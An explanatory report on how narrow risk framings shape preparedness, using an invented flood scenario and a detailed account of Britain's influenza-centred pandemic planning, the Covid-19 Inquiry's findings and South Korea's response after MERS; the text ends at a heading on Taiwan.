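# Narrow framings of pandemic, biological and AI risk, and their effect on preparedness

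## What is a risk framing, and how does it become a plan?

A risk framing is the simplified account of a risk's cause, course, victims and remedies that an institution uses to plan. Governments and companies use such accounts to prepare for pandemics, attacks with biological weapons and, more recently, harm from artificial intelligence (AI). They have little choice, because nobody can train staff or buy equipment for disaster in general. Preparedness means the plans, legal powers, people, stocks and practice that are in place before an emergency. A capability is something a responder can do once the emergency has begun, such as testing a population for a virus or shutting down a data centre.

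A narrow framing leaves out plausible causes, courses or consequences that would call for different preparations. Every account of a risk leaves something out, but most omissions are harmless because they would not change the preparations. A fire crew can use the same hose whether a toaster or a heater started the fire, but not on a pan of burning oil, because water makes an oil fire worse. The criticism that Britain planned for pandemic influenza and then met a coronavirus therefore depends on whether the two diseases needed different preparations.

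Narrow framing is easily confused with ignorance or with a mistake about probability. An imaginary town sits on a river, with a reservoir in the hills above it. Hydrologists have used the council's century of river records to calculate, correctly, that the lower streets flood about one year in twenty. The council plans only for river floods, and then the dam bursts on a dry day.

The council left the dam out of its plan because it had asked only how high the river would rise, not where else water might come from. It knew about the dam, which anyone could see from the high street, and its figure for the river was right, but it had never tried to produce one for the dam. Another century of river records would have improved the plan and still left the dam out. A narrow framing can persist even when research has filled gaps in knowledge and better estimates have corrected errors about probability.

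### From framing to response

Several steps lie between the council's framing and what happens in June, and in a real government different people take each one. Planners first turn the framing into a scenario, a specific story with quantities. In the Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry in Britain's public list of national risks, rain falls for two weeks, rivers overflow their defences at night in a large urban area, and forecasters aim to give at least three days' notice. Security specialists and AI developers often write a threat model, which sets out the steps from a cause or an actor to a harm, and use it to decide what to test for and guard against.

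Three days is long enough to put up temporary barriers, bring in mobile pumps and move people who need help, so the town decides it needs these capabilities. The council buys the barriers and pumps and connects its siren to a river gauge. Every autumn, staff rehearse their response to a forecast by putting up the barriers and busing elderly residents to a school on the far side of town. The exercise goes well because it uses the same scenario that guided the purchases. It tests whether the town can carry out its plan, so it can't reveal that the town has prepared for the wrong kind of flood.

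Officials make different assumptions for a dam. The Cabinet Office's *Reservoir/dam collapse* describes little or no warning, no time to evacuate nearby homes, and a search afterwards for people under rubble and sediment. If the dam collapsed in the invented town, the gauge would show a normal river until water was in the streets. The barriers would still be in their depot, and the school is in the valley below the dam.

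Some of the preparation still helps. The Cabinet Office lists the same pool of more than 100 specialist flood rescue teams for both emergencies, and the buses and blankets are useful after any flood. A narrow plan therefore wastes less when the expected and actual emergencies need more of the same capabilities, and that overlap has to be worked out case by case.

British planners follow much the same sequence. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, government departments and local resilience forums (partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies) use official worst-case scenarios to write response plans and build capabilities. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) reports that Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, told a parliamentary committee that the national risk assessment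 was the starting point for all the government's preparedness work.

The sequence can also fail for reasons unrelated to framing. If the council had put the dam in its plan but refused to pay for a siren, the same people would have drowned despite the broader risk assessment. Anyone who blames a disaster on a narrow framing has to show that the plan left out the possibility and that the institution would probably have acted on it if it had been included.

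### Where possibilities drop out

The ordinary tools of risk assessment can exclude a possibility without anyone deciding to ignore it, which may be how the council came to overlook the dam.

A risk register is an official list of risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK government keeps an internal one, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The public version has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

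Compilers cannot include every risk, and an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls the assessment "pragmatically selective". Officials could leave out a risk if they put its chance below 1 in 100,000 a year, if it would not stretch central government, if its consequences resembled those of a more likely risk, or if they had too little evidence to assess it. An earlier paper, from about 2016 and also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set the threshold for natural hazards and accidents at 1 in 20,000 over five years, equivalent to the same annual chance.

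Each filter is reasonable. The earlier paper's example of merging is a single risk of an explosive attack on a crowded place, instead of separate entries for a shopping centre and a street. In the town, though, the same rule would merge river floods and dam bursts, because both leave wet houses and homeless families. An official would enter "flooding" once and describe the likelier version, losing the difference in warning time that was decisive in June. The evidence filter is more awkward still, because a risk that nobody has studied stays off the list, and departments then have less reason to study it. Officials did keep a file of "risks under review" for such cases.

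Ranking brings its own losses. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, the authors give a common engineering measure, in which the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do:

expected loss = probability × loss

With invented figures for the town, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
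|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 1 in 20 | £10 million | £500,000 |
| Dam burst | 1 in 20,000 | £2 billion | £100,000 |
| Dam burst, if ten times likelier | 1 in 2,000 | £2 billion | £1 million |

On the first estimate, the river matters five times as much as the dam, and a council that can afford only one project buys pumps. If the engineers are wrong by a factor of ten, the dam matters more. Errors of that size are ordinary. The House of Lords committee found that uncertainty about likelihood in the national assessment could span at least an order of magnitude. The product also doesn't show that the town would recover from a £10 million flood but might not recover from a £2 billion one.

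In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. This makes a risk assessment a visible list, so a reader can ask whether it is complete. A total expected loss doesn't show which scenarios were included. It sums only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so omitting one has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

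Most registers use a coarser tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. In its 2026 guide, the UK government uses five bands for each, and judges likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts. The town's dam risk, with a likelihood of about 0.025% over five years, falls in the lowest band, "below 0.2%", together with risks almost eight times as likely. The impact scale stops at 5, "catastrophic", so a disaster far above that threshold scores the same as one that just reaches it. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the Lords committee that capped scales like this understate high-impact risks.

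Under the method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, risks in the red area of the grid were likely to get their own plan, while planners could deal with lesser risks generically. Yet Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses one of his examples, in which a matrix ranks two hazards from leaking fuel in the wrong order.

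For every entry, British officials also write a reasonable worst-case scenario, a single severe but plausible version of the risk that excludes highly unlikely extremes. They use it to decide how much to prepare. These scenarios have a good purpose, to stop departments from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. But the House of Lords committee described each one as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely.

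Preparing for the "worst case" also prepares planners for milder cases only if the cases differ in size alone, although the phrase suggests that it always does. Barriers against two metres of river water will also stop one metre, but not if that metre arrives from another direction in ten minutes. Three past and serving chief scientific advisers told the committee that planners should consider several scenarios within a risk. The older method paper did call for a milder and a more severe version beside the main scenario, but these differed in size more than in kind.

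Disaster specialists divide risk differently. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), treats it as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. In a flood, the hazard is the water, and exposure means the people and buildings in its path. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to harm, such as a care home on one floor whose residents cannot climb stairs. Capacity is the skills and resources people have for coping. Nathaniel Cooke, in an essay for forecasters, warns against putting numbers into the formula, because its components overlap. He values it because it shows several places to intervene, whereas people who think only about hazards see risk as a matter of chance.

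The model would have helped the council. An electricity substation on low ground is vulnerable to water from any source, and moving it uphill helps whichever flood arrives. But planners normally map exposure to a particular hazard, and on a map of the river's floodplain, the houses below the dam look safe. In a real example of how much such a map can miss, Professor Jim Hall told the Lords committee that flooding threatens 15% of the country's homes, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is itself at risk of flooding. *Updating Mental Models of Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the national flood insurance programme in the United States still relies on historical floodplain maps, which understate the floods that a warmer climate will bring.

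### Why planners simplify all the same

The council at least had a record for the river. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. According to the Cabinet Office, Britain has had no catastrophic dam failure since 1925, but an engineer can infer little from that about a particular dam. One expert may worry about erosion inside the embankment and another about earthquakes, and there is no run of past failures to settle the disagreement. The same problem is harder with new pathogens and new AI systems.

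Planners can act on a risk without knowing its probability. The Environment Agency's *Reservoir Flood Extents* maps where the water would go if each large reservoir in England failed on a day when rivers were at normal levels, but gives no likelihood of failure. A planner can still see from the map that a school in the flooded area would be a bad place for a shelter.

Planners have to simplify. Staff need a specific scenario to rehearse, and a purchasing officer needs to know how many pumps to buy; neither can work from every possible future at once. Longer lists of risks do not solve the problem either. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that a register of 38 risks on a five-by-five grid was not much of a guide to where resources should go. The committee agreed that the internal assessment was too long to be useful, but in the same chapter it asked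 for more scenarios, analysis of cascading failures and a 15-year outlook. Both complaints are fair, but they are hard to address together because these additions would make the assessment longer.

One compromise is to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as lost power or large numbers of displaced people. British officials collect these into national planning assumptions, but they draw them from the risks already in the assessment, so they can still miss a consequence that no listed risk would produce. Analysts have also developed methods for choosing plans that perform tolerably across many scenarios, though using them takes some time and money.

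### Three kinds of narrowness, two kinds of error

A framing can be narrow about causes, the course of events, or remedies. The town's framing was narrow about causes because it covered only the river. If the council had listed the dam but assumed that water always rises over several days, its framing would have been narrow about the course of events, and it would have bought the same barriers. Even a council that understands both floods may have a narrow view of remedies, thinking only of walls and pumps and not of moving the substation or putting a siren below the dam. A pandemic plan can fail in the same ways if planners consider only one family of viruses, assume that the disease will spread at one speed, or rely on drugs alone.

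Framings that are narrow about how events unfold often favour sudden harms over slow ones. The UK government separates acute risks, which strike as distinct events, from chronic risks, which do their damage gradually, and assesses the two by different methods. It classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk. Cooke summarises an argument by the scholar Karin Kuhlemann that research on catastrophe concentrates on threats that start suddenly and clearly belong to one academic field, and neglects those that build up slowly across several fields. An institution that waits for a distinct event before acting may have no set point at which to start its plan for a gradual harm.

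Planners can fail to prepare for a threat that occurs, or spend money on one that doesn't. With a fixed budget, reducing the risk of one error usually raises the risk of the other, since money spent on a siren below the dam can't be spent on river defences. A single framing can also lead to both errors, as when a council buys a second set of pumps for a river that stays within its banks and leaves the dam without a siren.

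It is easy to see afterwards that a threat was missed, but much harder to show that money spent on preparation was wasted. If a river floods one year in twenty, the chance of ten years without a flood is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so even a council that was right to buy pumps should expect them to go unused for a decade. If the threat is a person, the preparations may have deterred an attack. To call the money wasted, a critic has to show that the planners had good reason at the time to think the threat less likely or less harmful than they did, or that the same sum would have done more good elsewhere.

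## How did planning for influenza shape Britain's response to Covid-19?

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. A few months later a new coronavirus was spreading through the population, and on 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home, which it had no plan for. Baroness Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

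The inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence, so its first report shows more of how government works internally than outsiders usually see. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) draws on more than 18,000 documents, more than 200 written statements and 68 witnesses. A reader can trace the influenza assumption from the risk assessment to particular things that Britain lacked in January 2020. The report also contains considerable evidence against blaming the assumption for everything.

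### Two scenarios and nothing between them

Pandemic influenza ranked first in the government's risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because three had occurred in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. Officials had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, which covered any emerging disease except influenza and assumed a far smaller outbreak.

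| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

"Casualties" are people harmed but not killed. In 2019, officials allowed for 4,100 times as many deaths from influenza as from any other new disease. They had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza spread to millions of people.

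The small scenario goes back to February 2013, when the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert group in the Department of Health, advised on emerging infections. The committee thought such an event "likely" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department needed numbers, so it took them from SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003, and arrived at a figure of 200 deaths. Britain had 368 suspected cases of SARS, one confirmed infection and no deaths. Planners who worked from SARS alone would expect a new disease to be dangerous to those who caught it but to spread too poorly to cause a pandemic. Hallett calls this a significant error.

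The two sets of figures are also hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about the response. Officials calculated the influenza deaths as if nobody would try to slow the disease, because they thought the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. In the 2019 figures for an emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Hallett infers the same assumption for 2014 and 2016 because the numbers are similar. Part of the gap between 820,000 and 200 deaths therefore reflects the assumed responses rather than the viruses, which a planner comparing the two entries could easily have missed.

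The likelihood cut-offs probably did little harm. Officials used a cut-off of 1 in 20,000 over five years in 2014 and 2016, and 1 in 100,000 over one to two years in 2019, which was as strict or slightly looser. Either cut-off would have excluded a coronavirus pandemic only if officials expected fewer than one every 100,000 years. Yet coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks of two diseases since 2002, SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome).

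Officials took influenza to represent every pandemic, so they left out the possibility of a pandemic caused by something else.

Between 2008 and 2019 the government repeatedly stated in its risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for the plan, the government disclosed no UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any other "high consequence infectious disease", the official term for a rare, often fatal infection that needs specialist care. Hallett received only two interim documents, one on SARS that the Health Protection Agency wrote in December 2003 and one on MERS from 2014 that Public Health England had marked for internal use. She was not satisfied that the national plans had ever existed.

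### The 2011 strategy

In November 2011 the Department of Health published the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*. In January 2020 it was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had adopted it too. Hallett finds nothing wrong with its aims, which were to limit the damage to health, society and the economy and to keep the public's trust. The strategy also said that plans should suit a wide range of scenarios and could be used for an outbreak of SARS. Officials summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

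The difficulty lay in a premise about remedies. The authors thought that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in the country where it arose or on its arrival in Britain, and that local measures to slow it could not be relied on to buy time. If that is so, all that remains is to look after the sick and bury the dead. They assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, that gives:

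67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

Britain's influenza plans set local planners the aim of "cop[ing] with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the three worst weeks. Hallett points out that people who called Britain well prepared were claiming, knowingly or not, that it could cope with deaths on this scale.

Epidemiologists distinguish two ways of fighting an epidemic without a vaccine. Mitigation slows the spread so that hospitals face a lower peak, but about as many people still catch the disease in the end. Suppression is meant to reduce infections until the epidemic shrinks, so that most people avoid catching the disease, at least for a time. The 2011 strategy described the effect of mitigation as "not certain" and did not mention suppression. It included advice to stay at home, wash hands and limit close contact, but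 it relied on voluntary compliance, encouraged those who were well to carry on with normal life, and reserved legal compulsion for extreme circumstances.

Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. That view suited him, because it spread the blame to his predecessors, and he had been in charge of the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic. But the argument is a good one, because the government would also have had no plan to stop people catching influenza if a severe influenza pandemic had struck in 2020. On this view, considering too few remedies did more harm than considering too few causes.

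Jeremy Hunt, Hancock's predecessor as health secretary, agreed with him. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He accepted that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else has failed. Such a fallback was worth having, but it made up nearly all of Britain's plan.

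Nobody revised the strategy in the eight years before the pandemic, so it included no lessons from the Ebola or MERS outbreaks, or from any exercise held after 2011. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant only a minor update.

When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the influenza plan. The government "neither applied it nor adapted it", according to the chair's statement from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, called lockdown "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to begin it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve.

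George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had never planned for a whole population staying at home for months, and that as far as he knew no other western treasury had either. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness attributed part of a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020 to lockdown, and noted that the risk assessments still did not fully describe the effects of such measures.

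### Five flaws and the capabilities Britain lacked

Hallett identifies five major flaws in the government's risk assessment. They can be roughly matched to missing capabilities, though she doesn't do this herself and several of the gaps had more than one cause.

| Flaw in the risk assessments | What officials left unprepared as a result |
|---|---|
| Reliance on one pandemic scenario, influenza | Testing and contact tracing for a new disease with many thousands of cases |
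| Planning for the effects of a disease and not for preventing its spread | Isolation of large numbers of people, and health measures at the border |
| Little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, sets off others | An estimate of what lockdown would do to schools, jobs and public finances |
| Little attention to long-term risks and vulnerable people | A practical way to find and protect people at risk from the disease or the response |
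| A weak link between the assessment and practical capability | A check that enough laboratories, tracers, hospital beds and protective equipment existed |

Both scenarios made large-scale testing seem unnecessary. There was little point in testing and tracing on a large scale if half the population was going to catch influenza whatever anyone did, and a small system would be enough if any other new disease would cause only about 2,000 casualties. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency called a few hundred cases "large scale" and had never planned for mass testing or mass contact tracing. At a meeting of the government's influenza modelling group in January 2017, the agency acknowledged that it might run short of laboratory capacity, but said it had done everything it could about this and was unlikely to turn to private laboratories.

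The UK Covid-19 Inquiry returned to the subject in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but there was no widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months. In March the government stopped testing and tracing in the community because it lacked enough tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. The inquiry judged that the system the government later built worked extremely well, so Britain had the ability to organise large-scale testing but started late.

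Hospitals prepared on the same small scale. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, NHS England set up a programme for high consequence infectious diseases, mainly airborne ones such as SARS and MERS. It commissioned four specialist centres across England, each with two beds. This was an improvement for imported cases, and Hallett counts it as a success. She also asks why the people planning for these diseases worked so separately from those planning for pandemics, because the former routinely used testing, tracing and isolation, which could have been designed to scale up.

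In September 2016 the board of the Department of Health recognised that the department would face "significant issues" if it had to track or quarantine thousands of people. Officials had begun a study of how East Asian countries managed quarantine, but the department suspended it in a "workload prioritisation exercise", and it was still on hold in 2020. The narrow focus on influenza probably made the study look dispensable, though a department with more staff might have finished it anyway.

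The obstacles at the border were partly legal, because the UK government controls the border but health measures there are devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Public Health England reviewed its services at ports in 2017 and found that no document explained how the agencies should work together. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of contingency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, too late to complete before the pandemic. According to LBC, the inquiry's later report calls the decision not to bring in widespread border measures at the outset a "missed opportunity" to slow the spread.

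The focus on influenza explains the problems with protective equipment least well, because nurses need masks and gowns in an influenza pandemic too. Silver Swan, an influenza exercise held in Scotland in 2016, had already raised the issue of protective equipment. Yet the inquiry found the emergency stockpiles in a "perilous state", according to UKNIP's *Covid Inquiry finds billions wasted on PPE as NHS entered pandemic unprepared*, a news summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Procurement (Module 5) Report* (2026). Only about a third of England's stored face masks were usable, and Scotland had no stockpile of the closer-fitting FFP3 respirators. The government then spent £14.9 billion on equipment during the pandemic and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Hancock also described difficulty in getting stock out of the warehouses quickly. A properly maintained influenza stockpile would have left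 Britain better equipped for Covid-19.

### The warnings

The H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic of 2009 and 2010 tested some of Britain's assumptions, but it was mild for most people who caught it. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government afterwards, judged it proportionate and effective. However, she thought a more severe disease would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner and forced them to treat patients instead of containing the spread. She was also uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios, because people could mistake them for predictions. Her main recommendation was that ministers should decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response in proportion to the risk. The 2011 strategy, which followed her review, adopted proportionality as a principle but did not work out which measures would be proportionate to which kind of disease. Hallett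 thinks the mildness of the outbreak gave officials a false sense of security.

Two successive chief scientific advisers raised concerns about how the government assessed risks and used the results. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport told the prime minister that departments used the national risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up after them, but only unevenly to prevent them. He repeated this to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014. His successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to the Cabinet Office in July 2019 that its method did not capture well how one risk sets off another.

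Two exercises in 2016 resembled the events of 2020 more closely. In February the Department of Health ran Exercise Alice in London to see how England would cope with a large outbreak of MERS. In the simulation, three patients arrived in hospital with symptoms, and the outbreak grew to 50 laboratory-confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined around 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary or enforced, and whether hotels could house people.

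Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, which included developing a MERS test with a plan for increasing capacity, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior official, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that it had partly carried out some of them, but it completed neither the South Korean briefing nor the work on quarantine. Local councils, which would have had to help people in isolation, did not learn of the exercise until 2022. In its own review in September 2020, the department conceded that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood the Asian response more fully.

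Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, the devolved nations, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. They acted out the response through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They found too little spare capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead.

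Because the exercise began in week seven, nobody could practise stopping the disease. Exercise Alice involved a coronavirus and covered containment, but it ended at 50 cases. According to Hallett, no one in the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic.

In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, with Theresa May, then prime minister, taking part. It agreed that the government should consider whether encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, that planners should use scenarios for the various forms a pandemic might take, and that officials should look at more radical ways to control transmission. The discussion was still about influenza, but each of these points would have taken planning beyond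 the 2011 strategy.

Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose April 2017 work plan omitted all three. The subcommittee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union under Operation Yellowhammer. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were incomplete.

### Was Covid-19 a black swan?

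Hancock and lawyers for several departments told the inquiry that the pandemic was a "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an unprecedented catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If so, planners could hardly be blamed for leaving it out of their plans.

Hallett rejects the claim that a coronavirus pandemic was beyond reasonable contemplation. She argues that one was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, even if its date was not, and that the health department and the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat made a fundamental error by leaving it out of the risk assessments. The government's own files support her. In 2013 its expert committee called another emerging infection likely, and in 2016 officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak.

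The focus on influenza can be partly defended. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that no one can foresee everything. Experts throughout the western world advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, accepts that it was and still is. She also thinks it was rational to keep both an influenza scenario and a small one based on SARS, but she criticises officials for having only those two. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, said it lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios.

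The list lacked a disease that was not influenza but could still reach half the population. Officials had already considered these two features in separate diseases and only had to consider them together. This criticism therefore relies less on hindsight than the usual complaint that a list should have included whatever happened next.

### How much did the framing cause?

Officials left a coronavirus pandemic out of their plans. This is as well established as such an omission is likely to be for any emergency, but it is less clear whether they would have acted on plans that included one.

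Britain also failed to make some of the preparations that an influenza pandemic would have required, most clearly in social care. Exercise Cygnus showed that care homes and home-care services could not take the patients whom hospitals would need to discharge. Officials added the problem to their work plan, but had still not solved it in January 2020, three years after the exercise. The government also failed to stockpile the masks it needed. Both needs were part of the risk it had officially recognised, so mentioning coronaviruses in the 2019 assessment would not by itself have produced a national testing system.

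However, officials did sometimes make the preparations they had decided they needed. In response to Ebola they screened travellers at airports, traced contacts and opened the specialist beds, and after Cygnus they finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing excess deaths. Planning for a broader scenario would probably have led them to make some of the missing preparations, most likely the cheaper ones.

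Operation Yellowhammer took people away from pandemic planning in all four nations. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, replied that it had also made the country "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Other witnesses told the inquiry that it had added to the stocks of critical medicines. But the work that followed Cygnus was already behind schedule before Yellowhammer took up so much effort, and Hallett concludes that this work would have missed its deadline anyway.

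Britain was also vulnerable for reasons unrelated to how planners pictured a pandemic. Professor Dame Sally Davies, Whitty's predecessor, told the inquiry that the health service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade. According to the Homecare Association (2026), which represents home-care providers, the inquiry's third report found that health systems were already stretched beyond capacity when the pandemic began. The population also had high levels of heart disease, diabetes, respiratory illness and obesity. Professors Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot, experts on health inequality, told the inquiry that health among the poorest people was getting worse. All of this would have raised the death toll from a severe respiratory disease under any plan. Hallett lists long-term ill health among the things that risk assessors neglected, so one could argue that it belongs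 to the framing, but assessors would not have had the budget or the powers to fix it even if they had recorded it.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), all four governments failed to grasp the scale and urgency of the threat in early 2020. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown a week later. Modelling cited in the report suggests that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48% according to RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). These figures imply about 48,000 deaths in England in the first wave, 240 times the UK-wide total in the 2019 scenario for any new disease except influenza.

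The 23,000 figure is a model's estimate for a scenario that never happened, so nobody can check it directly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, wrote to the inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented the modelling. The figure also counts only the effect of changing the lockdown date, with everything else unchanged. The inquiry thinks that if the governments had brought in milder restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

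Narrow planning only partly explains why ministers acted late. The health department had given them misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, which made delay feel safer than it was. With little testing, they could not see how far the virus had spread, and because nobody had planned for a lockdown, they had to work out what it involved as they went along. But ministers could have asked people earlier to stay at home if they were ill and to see fewer others. That advice did not depend on laboratory testing and was already in the 2011 strategy.

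A broader plan could have left the government better prepared for Covid-19. The inquiry's report on testing, as LBC summarises it, attributes the slow start to a lack of planning, ignorance of what public and private laboratories could do, and a failure to work with those laboratories and with councils experienced in contact tracing. Officials could have dealt with much of this in advance and at moderate cost by surveying the laboratories, agreeing terms with them and deciding how to recruit tracers. They could also have settled who had authority over health measures at the border, and estimated how closing schools would affect children, so that ministers did not first face that question during an emergency. Most of this work would also have been useful in a severe influenza pandemic.

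A good plan could not have guaranteed that the virus stayed out, or given the health service spare beds and a healthier population to treat. It also could not have specified the day on which to act. Ministers would still have had to decide in February or early March, on incomplete data, whether to disrupt the lives of 67 million people to prevent deaths that had not yet happened.

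## Did other countries and the World Health Organization make the same mistake?

Other countries offer a rough comparison for judging how much the focus on influenza mattered, since we can't know how 2020 would have gone in Britain with a different plan. South Korea and Taiwan had each experienced an outbreak of a deadly coronavirus and had strengthened their defences afterwards, while officials in Britain and much of the West still regarded influenza as the main danger. If the framing made a large difference, South Korea and Taiwan should have been able to do things in early 2020 that Britain could not.

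### South Korea after MERS

In 2015 a single infected traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where 186 people caught it. According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, 38 of them died. Patients infected in hospital made up 44% of cases, and "superspreaders" accounted for 83% of transmissions.

After SARS, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, urged governments to prepare for pandemics. In 2007, South Korea's disease-control agency set up a division for crises caused by new infections. The country also already had a national disaster plan that outlined general actions for different phases. MERS still spread through 17 hospitals, so a plan that covers new diseases is evidently of little use until people have the means to carry it out.

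According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the health ministry's 2016 review of the outbreak found that investigators had ended it by finding patients, isolating them and quarantining the people they had exposed, rather than with a new drug or vaccine. This depended on quick diagnosis, since any patient who went undiagnosed for a few days could become the next superspreader.

South Korea's National Assembly amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* reports that the changes required officials to publish where patients had been and how they had travelled, set a procedure for choosing isolation sites, and gave officials the legal power to make people take a test. People in isolation became entitled to paid leave, so they lost less income by obeying the rules. The government also opened an operations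 centre that watches for outbreaks around the clock and regularly simulates them. *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea* reports that, in an emergency, regulators could now authorise a new test in one or two weeks instead of several months.

When Covid-19 arrived, South Korean companies quickly developed test kits. The country had more than 18 laboratories and 633 testing sites, including drive-through clinics, and could test over 20,000 people a day, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. Public Health England had never planned for testing on that scale. South Korea, with a population of about 52 million, recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid-19 by the end of 2020.

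Its approach intruded on people's privacy. During the pandemic the government increased the penalties for breaking isolation and gave local authorities access to location data. It also had to add safeguards that limited what officials could publish about patients and required them to delete the data afterwards.

### Taiwan after SARS

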